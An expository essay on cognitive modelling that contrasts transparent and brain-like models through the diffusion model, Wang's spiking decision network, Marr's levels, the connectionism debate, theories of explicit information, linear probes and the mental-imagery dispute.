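# Transparent models and brain-like models in the study of minds and trained networks

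## Two ways for a model of a mind to be good

A model of a mind is a simplified description, usually a set of equations or a computer program, that researchers build to explain how something produces its behaviour. The thing they want to explain, called the target system, may be a brain, an animal, a person, a machine, or an artificial neural network that has learned its task from examples.

Researchers want these models to be transparent and implementationally plausible. A model is transparent (older texts say "perspicuous") if people can follow its variables and steps and use them to predict what it will do. It is implementationally plausible to the degree that its parts and connections match the physical parts and connections of the target system. A model can have a lot of one quality and very little of the other, and it is then unclear how much researchers can conclude from it about the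 target system.

### A short program and two thousand neurons

In a much-repeated experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots. Some percentage of the dots, called the coherence, drift together to the left or right, while the rest move at random. The monkey reports the direction by moving its eyes. As coherence falls, the monkey takes longer and makes more mistakes. Two very different models reproduce this pattern.

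The diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, fits into a few lines of code. Call the momentary evidence for left s_L and the evidence for right s_R. The model keeps one running total, X, which starts at zero and changes according to

dX/dt = s_L − s_R + noise

The model chooses left when X reaches a threshold +θ and right when X reaches −θ. The reaction time is the time X takes to reach either threshold, plus a constant for seeing the dots and moving the eyes.

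A reader can work out from the equation why haste causes errors. The real difference between the two sides, the signal, adds up in proportion to time. The random jolts, the noise, partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only with the square root of time. Over four times as long, the signal grows fourfold and the noise twofold, so a higher threshold gives slower but more accurate choices. At zero coherence, s_L equals s_R, so only noise remains and the model is equally likely to choose either side.

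In *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits* (2002), the neuroscientist Xiao-Jing Wang simulated the same decision with a network of 2,000 spiking neurons, whose properties he took from physiological measurements. One group of excitatory cells favours left and another favours right. The cells within each group excite each other, and both groups drive a shared pool of inhibitory cells that damps both. A small lead in firing rate grows until one group fires fast and the other has nearly stopped.

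The simulated network reached 82% correct at a coherence of about 8%, while monkeys in two experiments needed 6% and 15% to reach the same accuracy. The network's decision times ranged from 200 milliseconds on easy trials to 800 on hard ones, compared with 300 to 900 for the monkeys. Wang attributed the 100-millisecond difference to the time the animal needs to see and to move its eyes.

The two models answer different questions. In the diffusion model, one person may answer more slowly than another because of weaker evidence, a higher threshold, or more time spent on seeing and moving, and each of these affects speed and accuracy differently. But nothing in the model corresponds to a receptor, so it doesn't help predict what a drug will do.

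Wang's network helps somewhat there. Its excitatory cells act on each other mainly through NMDA receptors, whose current takes about 100 milliseconds to die away. When Wang used only AMPA receptors, which act in under 5 milliseconds, the network settled on a choice almost as soon as the dots appeared and could not accumulate evidence for more than tens of milliseconds. Based on this, Wong and Wang, in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions* (2006), suggested testing whether monkeys become more impulsive and less accurate after a drug blocks NMDA receptors in the parietal area where the decision seems to form.

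The network also fills gaps that Wang lists in the diffusion model. The equation subtracts right from left without a mechanism for doing so. It has no memory of the choice and no source for its noise, and its total never leaks away, as it would in any real circuit. In the network, shared inhibition performs the subtraction, background activity supplies the noise, and the winning group keeps firing after the dots vanish.

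Biological plausibility makes the network hard to follow. Wong and Wang acknowledge this difficulty with thousands of interacting neurons, and they had to build a transparent model of the network to understand it. They first averaged over each population of cells, which left 11 variables. They then held the firing rate of the bystander cells constant, replaced the inhibitory cells' response curve with a straight line, and assumed that everything faster than the NMDA current reaches its steady state instantly. This left two variables, so they could plot every state of the system on a plane and use the plot to explain why wrong choices take longer than right ones.

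### Marr's three levels

The usual terms for sorting such models come from the vision scientist David Marr. His book *Vision* (1982) sets out three levels at which one must understand any machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as an example.

At the top level, Marr asks what the register does and why. It adds, and he derives the reason for using addition rather than multiplication from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Buying an item and returning it should come to zero. He says these four conditions define addition.

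That claim is slightly too strong. A shop that combined two prices by cubing them, adding the cubes and taking the cube root would satisfy all four rules, yet it would charge about 1.26 for two items priced at 1 each. Marr needs another rule, for instance that n identical items cost n times the price of one. The slip doesn't harm his scheme, but it shows that reasonable-looking constraints can allow more than one answer even at the most abstract level.

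The middle level concerns representation and algorithm, that is, how the machine encodes numbers and the steps it takes from input to output. A register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. The notation matters because it determines which information is explicit, meaning usable without much further work.

The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child adding on paper may follow the same steps as a cash register's transistors. Marr also describes a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that runs a standard unbeatable algorithm for noughts and crosses.

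Marr insists that the levels constrain each other only loosely. Hardware favours some algorithms. Brains can form connections easily and have around ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, so parallel methods suit them better than they suit a conventional chip. But each level still leaves a wide choice, and some facts need an explanation at one level and not another. The afterimage of a light bulb is mostly a matter of physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing that flips between two apparent orientations. Few people would be satisfied with an explanation that described the neurons that switch but left out that the drawing has two sensible three-dimensional readings.

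In this scheme, the diffusion equation belongs to the middle level, and Wang's network extends to the bottom one. Marr thought the top level mattered most, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. As his comparison suggests, physical detail is not the same as understanding. Loose coupling between the levels also has a drawback, because a theorist who knows what a system computes still does not know which of the many possible algorithms it uses.

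### What a good fit does and does not establish

Three claims about a model of the monkeys' choices need different evidence: that it predicts the behaviour, that it helps us understand the behaviour, and that the target system works the way the model does. Someone whose model matches the choices may be tempted to make all three claims at once.

Prediction is the easiest to check, since it only requires comparing outputs, but it is poor evidence about what happens inside. Roxin and Ledberg (2008), in *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making*, showed mathematically that networks with two competing populations can generally be reduced to a one-variable diffusion equation, a nonlinear relative of the standard one, whatever the details of the network. *Spiking neural models for decision-making tasks with learning* (2026) proves that the standard diffusion model and a simple model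 that counts neural spikes yield comparable choices and reaction times. These results explain why such a crude equation predicts behaviour so well, but they also mean that we can infer little about the underlying network from its success. Models that produce the same outputs through different inner workings are called behaviourally equivalent.

Such equivalence may hold only for the conditions people have tested. Wang reversed the direction of the evidence partway through a trial. When the evidence was weak, a reversal after about 700 milliseconds did not change his network's choice. When the reversed evidence was very strong, above 70 to 80% coherence, it changed the choice every time, even after a full second. The standard diffusion model stops at its threshold, so it does not account for changes of mind.

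Whether a model provides understanding depends partly on the people who use it, and a model can provide it while being wrong about the mechanism. In 1976, Marr and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Experiments on human perception then convinced them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they published another, which Marr thought was roughly right. Their theory of what stereo vision has to compute stayed the same. The 1976 algorithm was still worth knowing because it showed one way to do that computation.

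The claim about mechanism is the hardest to support. In *Relating a Spiking Neural Network Model and the Diffusion Model of Decision-Making*, Umakantha, Purcell and Palmeri (2022) tested how much a good fit supports that claim, using Wang's network as the experimental subject. They changed one property of the network at a time, collected its choices and reaction times, and fitted the diffusion model to them.

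As one would hope, altered sensitivity to the input appeared in the diffusion model as a change in the rate at which evidence accumulates, and an altered threshold appeared as a change in threshold. But changes in background input, the strength of mutual excitation and the receptors' conductance also appeared as changes in threshold, although none of them has a direct counterpart in the diffusion model. A psychologist who fits the model to a patient and finds a raised threshold can therefore say that the patient behaves as a more cautious person would, but the fit doesn't show whether caution is the cause.

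Interventions, which are deliberate changes to one internal part, are better at telling rival designs apart. If the two groups of neurons inhibit each other within the same local circuit, then artificially exciting the "left" group should speed up choices of left and slow down choices of right. Wong and Wang point out that if the inhibition acted on the incoming signals instead, the model would not predict the slowing. An experiment that stimulated these neurons in monkeys found both effects, which favours local competition. The result doesn't show whether NMDA receptors do the slow accumulating. Testing that would require an intervention on the receptors.

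A model with realistic parts can score high on implementational plausibility and still have the circuit wrong. Wang reports that real neurons differ more between correct and mistaken trials than his simulated ones do, and that he did not try to match the full spread of reaction times.

### Symbols and networks in the 1980s

These distinctions became urgent when psychologists began to build models of thought out of networks. The older, "classical" approach treats thinking as the application of rules to sentence-like symbols. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a rule that takes any sentence of the form "p and q" and returns p, which turns "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower" into "Fred likes broccoli". A connectionist network consists of simple units, each holding a number, joined by connections of various strengths, with no such rule written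 into it. Each unit adds up what its neighbours send and passes on a result, and the network learns by adjusting the strengths.

Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the classical side in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Their main argument starts from the fact that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. We would expect this if thoughts are built from reusable symbols, since both thoughts contain the same pieces. They argued that connectionist models, which lack that kind of structure, don't explain why these abilities occur together.

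Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the brain could be a network and thinking could still be symbolic, because the two claims concern different levels. A theory of cognitive architecture, they say, is about states that represent things in the world and the processes that operate on those states. A network can be wired to run a symbol processor, as connectionists themselves agreed. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the standard arguments for connectionism are coherent only if networks describe the machinery that runs a classical architecture.

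Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected that reading. Fodor and Pylyshyn, writing the same year, already argue with his paper. In the networks he had in mind, no single unit stands for a concept, and each unit takes part in many patterns of activity. One model that learned the past tenses of English verbs represented "go" as a large pattern of activity over fine-grained sound features, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Exact laws govern the units, while words and rules describe the patterns' behavior only approximately.

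Smolensky says the symbolic account approximates the network roughly as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. How good the approximation is depends on the task. He expects a symbolic program to match a novice who consciously works through textbook rules very closely, but to match an expert's intuitions or a native speaker's fluent speech only roughly.

Each kind of machine can simulate the other, so a successful simulation does not show which kind better describes the mind. The disagreement is over whether a complete and exact account of thinking exists at the level of symbols. If it does, a psychologist can ignore the network, much as a programmer ignores transistors. Otherwise, people will depart from the symbolic rules in systematic ways that psychologists can predict only by studying the network.

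Neither paper contains evidence that settles this. The argument from families of thoughts shows that thinking has a broad pattern, which an approximate law can also produce. Smolensky said he was stating a position, not arguing for its scientific merit, and estimated that a serious empirical test was at least a decade away.

He also did not claim that his networks resembled brains in detail. He compared them with the cerebral cortex and found that both have a great many continuously changing quantities and store knowledge in adjustable connections. But neurons have locations in space, send discrete pulses over long distances, combine their inputs in complex ways, and use several kinds of signal, while his units have none of these features. He noticed that, as the networks grew more powerful, mathematical considerations were shaping their design more and neural ones less.

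Smolensky criticises the classical approach more sharply. He argues that rules stated in language serve a culture well because many people can share them, different people can check that they reach the same conclusions, and beginners can apply them. An expert's private intuition doesn't have to meet any of those demands, so there is no particular reason for it to take the form of rules. We can be suspicious of his own side's preference for tractable mathematics on the same grounds. In both cases, a modeller may mistake a preference for a fact about nature. A design may make a model easy to build and understand, but whether that is any reason to believe the target system shares the design can only be tested case by case.

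## A chess program with no rule about its queen: what explicit information is and why it helps

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tells of a programmer who criticised a rival's chess program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually expect to chase the program's queen around the board. But nothing in the program resembled the sentence "I should get my queen out early". Dennett's point was that we can usefully describe a system in terms of what it thinks without finding the thought anywhere inside it.

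In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) agrees that such descriptions are useful but asks what makes them true. The remark about the queen predicts the program's moves, but it doesn't help a programmer find where to fix the program.

### Where the queen's early moves could come from

According to Cummins, the place to start is what the machine builds while it runs, not the text of the program. A program might have a rule that sets the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If those circumstances often arise early, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the machine will often write "deploy the queen" into its memory, although no line of the program mentions a queen. Cummins finds this case boring because the information is explicit after all. He assumes instead that the machine never builds such a goal, and looks for other explanations.

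The information might lie in the order in which the program does things. A program that diagnoses faulty circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Whenever it is checking capacitors, the power supply must be fine, and the programmer can rely on that without storing it anywhere. Cummins calls this control-implicit information. Similarly, a chess program might consider its least valuable pieces first and move on to a more valuable one only if it finds no acceptable move. This should keep the queen from moving early. But if the programmer designed the scoring of moves for the middle and end of the game, the scoring may reward aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so moves by the lesser pieces score badly and the program gets to the queen much too soon.

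Information can also lie partly in the surroundings, and Cummins calls such information domain-implicit. His example is a set of directions to his house, "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." The directions fix where he lives, but finding the location requires following them through the streets or on a detailed map. If we also had directions to Paul's house, we couldn't tell from the directions alone whether Paul and Cummins live together. In chess, the opponents are part of the surroundings. A program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. The queen then comes out early, though nothing in the program is about the queen, and Cummins remarks that bringing it out early is really the opponent's goal.

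Finally, the program might contain the instruction to deploy the queen early. Cummins denies that this instruction is an explicit belief, though it looks like one. A rubber band stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching, and he thinks the chess program executes its instruction in much the same way. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds a record of them and consults it. But it cannot reason from the instruction or test it against evidence. The computer's disk may hold a copy of the instruction, but the chess program does not read that copy; the software that runs the chess program does.

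Against strong opponents, all of these programs could play alike, but they would need different repairs and would behave differently under other conditions. Scoring aggression less heavily in the opening should fix the program that runs out of acceptable moves, but not the one with an instruction about its queen. The program with poor tactics would probably keep its queen at home against a beginner who failed to exploit them. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" fits every version, so we can't use it to work out when the prediction will fail.

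Cummins would reserve "knows" and "believes" for information that a system represents and can reason with. But he thinks the rules a system executes matter more for explanation, because stored knowledge has no effect until a rule acts on it. If he is right, we can make a system transparent only by seeing which rules it executes and what they depend on in the outside world, as well as what it stores.

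### Thirty-seven in two notations

Even when a system represents something, the form of the representation matters. Marr defines a representation as a formal scheme that makes certain kinds of information explicit, together with an account of how the scheme does so. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, he illustrates this with numerals. The decimal numeral 37 shows that the number is three tens and seven ones. In binary, the same number is 100101, which shows that it is 32 + 4 + 1.

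Binary and decimal numerals carry the same information, since a simple procedure converts each into the other, but they make different questions easy to answer. In binary, 1,024 is a one followed by ten zeros, so we can easily see that it is a power of two. To find this out from the decimal numeral, most people would have to keep halving it. Similarly, 1,000 is easy to recognize as a power of ten in decimal but not in binary, where it is 1111101000. Marr concludes that any representation that makes some information explicit pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover.

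### Easy to point to, or quick to use

Marr's example suggests that we could measure explicitness by how much work it takes to get an answer. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh developed this idea in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), where he describes computation as making implicit information explicit. For example, the expression ∛125 uniquely specifies the number 5, but we have to calculate the cube root before we can use it as 5.

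This competes with the more intuitive view that information is explicit if we can point to the part of the system that means it. Kirsh calls that the structural view and his own the process view. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, attributes a strict structural view to Fodor and Pylyshyn, in which a distinct physical state must encode the information by its form, much as the letters on a page encode a word.

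Kirsh thinks the structural view gets its appeal from written words. A printed word has a place on the page, keeps its meaning in other sentences, and means something definite, and anyone who reads the language understands it at once. These properties usually go together, so we don't notice that we are relying on several of them. When something has only some of them, our intuitions about whether it is explicit contradict each other.

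Kirsh (2003), in *Implicit and Explicit Representation*, gives the example "police police police police police", a grammatical sentence meaning that officers who are policed by other officers also police other officers. Everything needed to understand the sentence is on the page, so its meaning ought to be explicit. But it also ought to be implicit, because readers have to work out which sense "police" has in each position, and very few can.

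Kirsh mistakenly calls the sentence unambiguous. It can also mean that officers police those officers whom officers police. But his argument doesn't depend on this example, because "The rat the cat the dog chased bit escaped" has only one sensible meaning and most people still have to puzzle it out.

He settles the conflict in favour of speed. According to Steiner, the 1990 conditions require that the system can separate its symbols easily, identify them trivially and read them in constant time. What a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it activates in constant time. An operation takes constant time if it never needs more than a fixed number of steps, however large the input. For example, we can tell whether a decimal number is even from its last digit alone, but the usual test for divisibility by three adds up all the digits, so it takes longer for longer numbers. By this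 criterion, decimal notation makes evenness explicit but not divisibility by three.

Robert Hadley, another cognitive scientist, objected that the criterion is far too strict because it excludes nearly all sentences of natural language. People read sentences word by word, so longer sentences take longer, and no general procedure for understanding them runs in constant time. Yet the sentence "the power supply is OK", printed on a screen, is about as explicit as information can get. Hadley also denied that our ordinary use of "explicit" is seriously confused, and proposed definitions that preserve most of the clear cases. He wanted to show that symbolic theorists and connectionists were having a meaningful argument about whether people represent rules and beliefs explicitly.

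A defender of Kirsh could reply that real sentences are short. One of the 1990 conditions requires a symbol to fit within the reader's span of attention. But capping the input's length leaves only finitely many inputs, so any procedure that always finishes has a maximum running time, and even very slow procedures would pass. We would have to ask instead whether that maximum is small, and that question has no sharp answer.

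So it makes more sense to treat explicitness as a matter of degree, as Kirsh's 2003 article does. It places representations on a continuum and counts information as explicit if the system extracts it in constant time, or quickly and without much help from its other parts. A representation's position also depends on who is reading it. Most of us have to calculate the fifth root of 3,125, but someone who has memorised the powers of five will immediately see that it is 5.

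At the far end of the continuum, extracting the information would take so much work that the system could never reliably use it. Kirsh says such information is not represented at all, even implicitly. His example is a vision program that works only if the surfaces of objects change smoothly. Its designer has to know about this assumption, but the program may have no terms for representing smoothness. Cummins would still count the assumption as information in the system. He and Kirsh need not disagree about how the program works, since Cummins also says that much of this information is not represented.

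The philosopher Andy Clark adds a second dimension to speed, the variety of ways the system can use the information. Steiner objects that some stages of vision may pass information only to the next stage, so that it has few uses even though it is physically present and affects what we see. He also complains that ease of access blurs the difference between information a system could use and information it is using now. A network's connection strengths, for example, store a great deal of information that is not in use at any given moment.

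Steiner therefore brings back a structural requirement. Information is explicit at a given time if the system contains, at that time, a distinct structure whose function is to carry it. The structure can be spread over many neurons and share some of them with other structures, as long as it doesn't coincide completely with another one. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also seeks a middle position, combining a structural condition with a continuous scale.

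We can compare models without choosing between these definitions. It is enough to say, roughly, that information is explicit if it can be used without much further work, as in Marr's cash register, provided we specify who or what is using it. The user may be another part of the system or a scientist studying the system, and what is explicit to one may be obscure to the other.

### A robot that returns to its charger

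An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a robot patrols a building and returns to its charger before its battery runs out. It records the metres it has driven since its last charge, d, and the minutes it has been switched on, t. One way to control it is with a short program:

battery = 200 − 2d − t

If battery is 40 or less, turn back. Otherwise, carry on.

Another way is to use a large table with 20,000 entries, one for every combination of d from 0 to 99 and t from 0 to 199. Each entry is either "turn back" or "carry on". We fill in the table by running the short program on every combination, then delete the program. Over this range, the robot behaves the same with the table as it did with the program.

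Suppose it turns back after 30 metres and 100 minutes, and we want to know why. In the short program, we inspect one variable, the battery estimate, and one threshold. The estimate was 200 − 60 − 100 = 40, which equals the threshold, and we can see that waiting used more charge than driving. In the table, the entry for 30 and 100 is "turn back", which we already knew. We could inspect the neighbouring entries until we noticed that the two actions meet along the line 2d + t = 160, and from this we might guess that driving and waiting both use something up.

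Next, we ask what would happen if the battery had a capacity of 300. We replace 200 with 300 in the short program and find that after 100 minutes the robot would turn back at 80 metres instead of 30. We also learn that fitting a larger battery wouldn't by itself change where the robot turns back, because the robot doesn't measure the battery's capacity and someone would have to edit the number.

We couldn't answer this question even if we studied all 20,000 entries of the table. The 160 is the capacity minus the reserve, and a capacity of 500 with a reserve of 340 would produce the same table. We also couldn't tell whether the designer wanted a fixed reserve of 40 or a reserve of one fifth of the capacity. With the larger battery, the robot would turn back at 2d + t = 260 under the fixed reserve and at 240 under the proportional one. The short program is easier to read, and it also contains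 assumptions that we cannot recover from the robot's behaviour.

The robot's behaviour is also much easier to change in the short program. We edit one number to allow for the larger battery and keep the reserve at 40. In the table, we have to change 8,690 entries and add new ones, because the robot can now drive more than 99 metres before turning back.

The table has its own advantages. If we want the robot to carry on in one particular situation, we change one entry, while the short program needs an extra rule. The table also gives the action in a single look-up, so by Kirsh's standard the action is at least as explicit to the robot in the table as in the short program. But the short program makes the battery level explicit, which helps us and would help any other part of the robot that used it, such as a warning light.

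Calling the variable "battery" also helps. If we had called it x17, we would have had to work out its meaning from the equation. But the name could mislead us, because the program only estimates the charge, and an old battery might be nearly empty when the estimate is still 80. With a readable variable, we can see what the program calculates, but we still need to check whether that matches the world.

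### Linear probes and what they leave open

Trained neural networks have no variable names. For each input, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers h₁, h₂, … hₙ, one for the activity of each unit. To find out whether those numbers contain some variable, researchers often use a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c

and answers yes if the score is above zero. They run the network on examples for which they know the right answer, record the activity, and adjust the weights w and the constant c until the probe's answers are as accurate as possible. The network itself stays the same. They then test the probe on new examples.

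The reason for keeping the probe simple fits Kirsh's account. A linear probe takes a weighted sum, and a unit in the next layer typically starts the same way, so the probe finds information that the network could extract in about one step. A more powerful classifier might do much of the computation itself, so we would learn less about how explicit the information was in the network.

Marr's numerals illustrate the difference. If a layer has six units that hold the binary digits of a number from 0 to 63, a linear probe can tell whether the number is odd by putting all its weight on the last digit. If the layer instead has a single unit whose activity equals the number, a linear probe will do hardly better than guessing, because odd and even numbers alternate along the scale and the probe can divide the scale at only one point. The unit's activity still determines whether the number is odd.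 A failed linear probe therefore shows only that a weighted sum cannot extract the information, which may still be present.

A successful probe is just as easy to misread. We could train a probe on the records of d and t kept by the robot with the table, to tell whether its battery is below half charge. The charge is below half whenever 2d + t is more than 100, so a probe with weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −100 will be correct every time. But only the probe calculates the battery level. The robot has no battery estimate and does nothing different when the charge falls below half. The probe would get the same perfect score on a robot that recorded d and t but never went home.

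The same thing can happen in a trained network. Its layers may pass along many facts about the input that later layers don't use, and some of these will be correlated with the variable the researchers are looking for. Even if the network does use that variable, it may rely on a copy in units that the probe doesn't read.

Researchers often check a probe by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does almost as well, it is probably powerful enough to learn the answers itself, whatever the network has computed. But the half-charge probe would pass this check easily, since no weighted sum of d and t can match 20,000 random labels. The check measures only the probe's power, so passing it doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds.

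Steiner's definition would exclude the half-charge probe, because nothing in the robot has the function of carrying the battery level. But researchers can't determine a structure's function from probe accuracy. They need to intervene. If they overwrite the battery estimate in the short program with 20, for example, the robot turns back at once, whatever d and t are.

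## Why a convenient model need not be nature's: mental images and an evolved circuit

Someone who found a robot that always turned back once 2d + t reached 160 would probably guess that it ran the short program, not the table with 20,000 entries, because the short program is easier to write, read and repair. That is a good guess if an engineer built the robot, since engineers like programs they can read. But if the controller came from an automatic search that judged controllers only by when the robot turned back, nothing in the search favoured readable programs.

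The guess relies on the argument from convenience, which runs like this:

1. The target system behaves in a certain way.
2. A model with a particular design behaves in the same way.
3. Of the known designs that behave this way, this one is the easiest to build and understand.
4. The process that produced the target system tends to pick designs that are easy to build and understand.
5. So the target system probably has this design.

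Theorists rarely write down premise 4, but their conclusion depends on it when several designs could produce the behaviour. If only one design could, premises 1 and 2 would be enough and convenience wouldn't matter. A long dispute about mental images shows how hard it is to rule out the other designs, and a circuit from 1996 shows what can happen when premise 4 is false.

### Turning objects in the mind

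The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* notes that writers often confuse the experience of seeing something in the mind with a picture-like representation that might underlie it. Everyone in the dispute accepted that people have the experience, but they disagreed about the format of the information behind it.

People deciding whether two drawings show the same object from different angles often say that they turn one object in their minds until it lines up with the other. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, measured how long this takes. Each of their eight participants judged 1,600 pairs of drawings. Each object was a rigid arm of ten cubes joined face to face, with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the objects had the same shape and differed by a rotation of 0 to 180 degrees. In the other half, the objects were mirror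 images of each other, so no rotation could make them match, and participants couldn't tell them apart by a feature that only one had.

When the shapes matched, response time rose linearly with the angle, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180, depending on the person. The average slope implies a turning speed of roughly 60 degrees per second. Telling participants the axis and direction in advance made them at most 20% faster, so Shepard and Metzler tentatively concluded that turning took up most of the time.

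Some of the matching pairs differed by a rotation in depth, like a chair turned to face another wall, and these took no longer than pairs that differed by a rotation on the page. The obvious explanation of the response times, that people have something like a flat picture in their heads and can turn it only so fast, doesn't explain this well. Turning an object in depth changes its outline and can bring hidden faces into view, which turning a flat picture on the page can't do. The participants said that they saw the drawings as solid objects and could turn them about either axis with equal ease.

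Other researchers questioned whether people turn a whole object. Some suggested that people compare the objects piece by piece, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Just and Carpenter, who tracked people's eyes during a version of the task, explained the straight line without involving the turning of an image. Also, nobody had told the participants to use imagery.

### An image as a display on a screen

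The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn built a working model of the picture idea. A computer can draw a picture on a screen from stored data that look nothing like a picture. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) proposed that mental images work similarly. On their account, the mind generates a temporary spatial display from more abstract information in long-term memory, and other processes, a "mind's eye", inspect the display and classify what it shows. In the computer simulation that Kosslyn wrote with Steven Shwartz, an image is a set of points that mark an object's outline in a two-dimensional space. The program rotates the object by moving the points in many small steps.

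This model is very transparent, since anyone can print out the display and look at it. It also suggests experiments. A written description can give an object's shape without its size, but a picture has to show the object at some size, with some distance between its parts. If people use a picture-like display, size and distance should affect how quickly they answer questions about a mental image.

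In one experiment, people memorised a map of an imaginary island with seven objects on it, such as a hut, a tree and a rock. They then imagined the map, focused on one object, and pressed a button when they had scanned across to another. They took longer when the objects were farther apart. Other participants also imagined the map and focused on one object, but only had to decide whether a second object was on the map, without necessarily looking for it on the image. Distance did not affect how long they took.

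Another experiment tested the best rival explanation for why people are slower to find the parts of small images, which is that they store a list of facts about cats and call up fewer of them when they imagine a small cat. If so, they should be quickest to find the facts they associate most strongly with cats. When nobody asks them to form an image, people do confirm that cats have claws faster than they confirm that cats have heads. But when they look for the parts on an image, they find the head, which is bigger, before the claws. Kosslyn and colleagues took this as evidence that the size of the part matters, not its place on a list.

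The psychologist and philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn had a different objection. *Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn, 2002) illustrates it with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, unless long-short-long-short comes first. An engineer could search the wiring and never find the cause, because the box is sending English words in Morse code and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e, except after c". If English were spelled differently, the same box would produce a different pattern.

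Pylyshyn thinks most imagery experiments are like this. Someone who agrees to imagine scanning a map tries to reproduce what would happen if they were looking at a real one. They know it takes longer to look across a longer distance, so they take longer. The timing reflects what they know about maps, so we can't use it to infer the format in which they store them. Pylyshyn's test is whether the pattern changes when people's beliefs about the imagined situation change. If it does, it doesn't come from the fixed machinery of the mind.

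His default position, which he calls the null hypothesis, is that thinking in images uses the same kind of representation as any other thinking and differs only in its subject matter. He admits that he doesn't really believe this, but he defends it because he thinks nobody has yet given a satisfactory account of how images differ.

The objection is strongest against the map experiment, whose instructions practically call for a simulation. It is weaker against mental rotation. Shepard and Metzler told people to answer as fast as they could, and tacit knowledge of how objects turn doesn't explain why people would act out a slow rotation if they had a quicker way to answer.

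### One process in two formats

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, pointed out that a claim about how the mind stores information predicts almost nothing unless we also know which processes use that information. He then showed that a change in the processes can offset a change in the storage format, leaving the predictions the same.

Suppose a model holds information in some form R, and a process P changes it. Let f be a rule that translates every R into an item R* in another format. The rule must be one-to-one, meaning that different R's always get different translations, so that a reverse rule, f⁻¹, can recover the original. We can now build a mimic that works on the translations. Its process is

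P* = f∘P∘f⁻¹

which we read from right to left. Translate back into the original format, apply P, and translate the result forward again. If the original model holds R, the mimic holds f(R), and one step of its process gives

P*(f(R)) = f(P(f⁻¹(f(R)))) = f(P(R))

The mimic now holds the translation of whatever the original holds, and the same will be true after every later step. When the original turns its final state into a response by some rule D, the mimic uses D∘f⁻¹, which gives the same response. So we cannot tell the two models apart by what they do in any situation.

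We can check this with a shape small enough to work out by hand. A 3 × 3 grid holds the letter L, with 1 for a filled cell and 0 for an empty one. Its rows from top to bottom are 100, 100 and 110. The process P rotates the grid a quarter turn clockwise, which gives 111, 100 and 000.

The mimic stores a list of coordinates instead. If the middle cell is (0, 0), the filled cells are (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1). The rule f converts the grid to the list, and f⁻¹ converts the list back to the grid. The list needs a fixed order, because otherwise the same grid would have several translations. Following the recipe f∘P∘f⁻¹ means drawing the grid, turning it, and reading off the coordinates of the filled cells, which are now (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, 0).

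The mimic doesn't need to draw a grid, because replacing every (x, y) with (y, −x) gives the same four pairs directly. Anderson makes the same point with the letter R. One model stores it as a grid of ones and zeros, and the other as statements about the lengths, angles and end points of its lines. To rotate the letter, the second model only has to change the angles between its points and the letter's axis.

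Even response times don't automatically separate the models. The mimic goes through the same number of steps as the original, so its times will match if each step takes equally long. Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had objected that a half turn should be especially easy in a model made of statements, since it could swap left with right and top with bottom. Anderson replied that a picture-based program needn't turn its picture gradually either. In our grid, a half turn means reading the nine cells in reverse order, which gives 011, 001 and 001. Turning in small steps is therefore an extra assumption in both models, although people find it natural for pictures because real objects turn gradually.

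### What could tell the formats apart

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem is too weak to support Anderson's conclusions. He lists several fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. That assumption could fail if one theory stores maps and the other stores only sentences. "The hut is to the left of the tree" fits maps with many different distances between the two, so we can't recover the map from the sentence. A theory that people remember only such sentences would have trouble explaining the map-scanning results.

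Anderson had included the condition in his proof, and he thought that enough statements could capture everything in a picture. That seems right, but it makes his result less dramatic. The theorem shows that a picture can't be distinguished from a complete description of it that includes every distance. Most people who believed that the mind uses descriptions meant much sparser ones, and experiments can count against those.

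A second reply is that the translations take time and machinery. Anderson accepted that it would be reasonable to reject the mimic if even its simplest possible version had to translate back and forth at every step. He also acknowledged that the mimic might need to run its steps faster than the original to keep up, and that good knowledge of the brain could rule this out.

Timing could help tell our two formats apart. A machine that uses the list and updates one pair of coordinates at a time needs four updates to turn the L, and more for a shape with more filled cells. A machine that turns the grid cell by cell always has to move nine cells. So if shapes with more filled cells take longer to turn, that favours the list.

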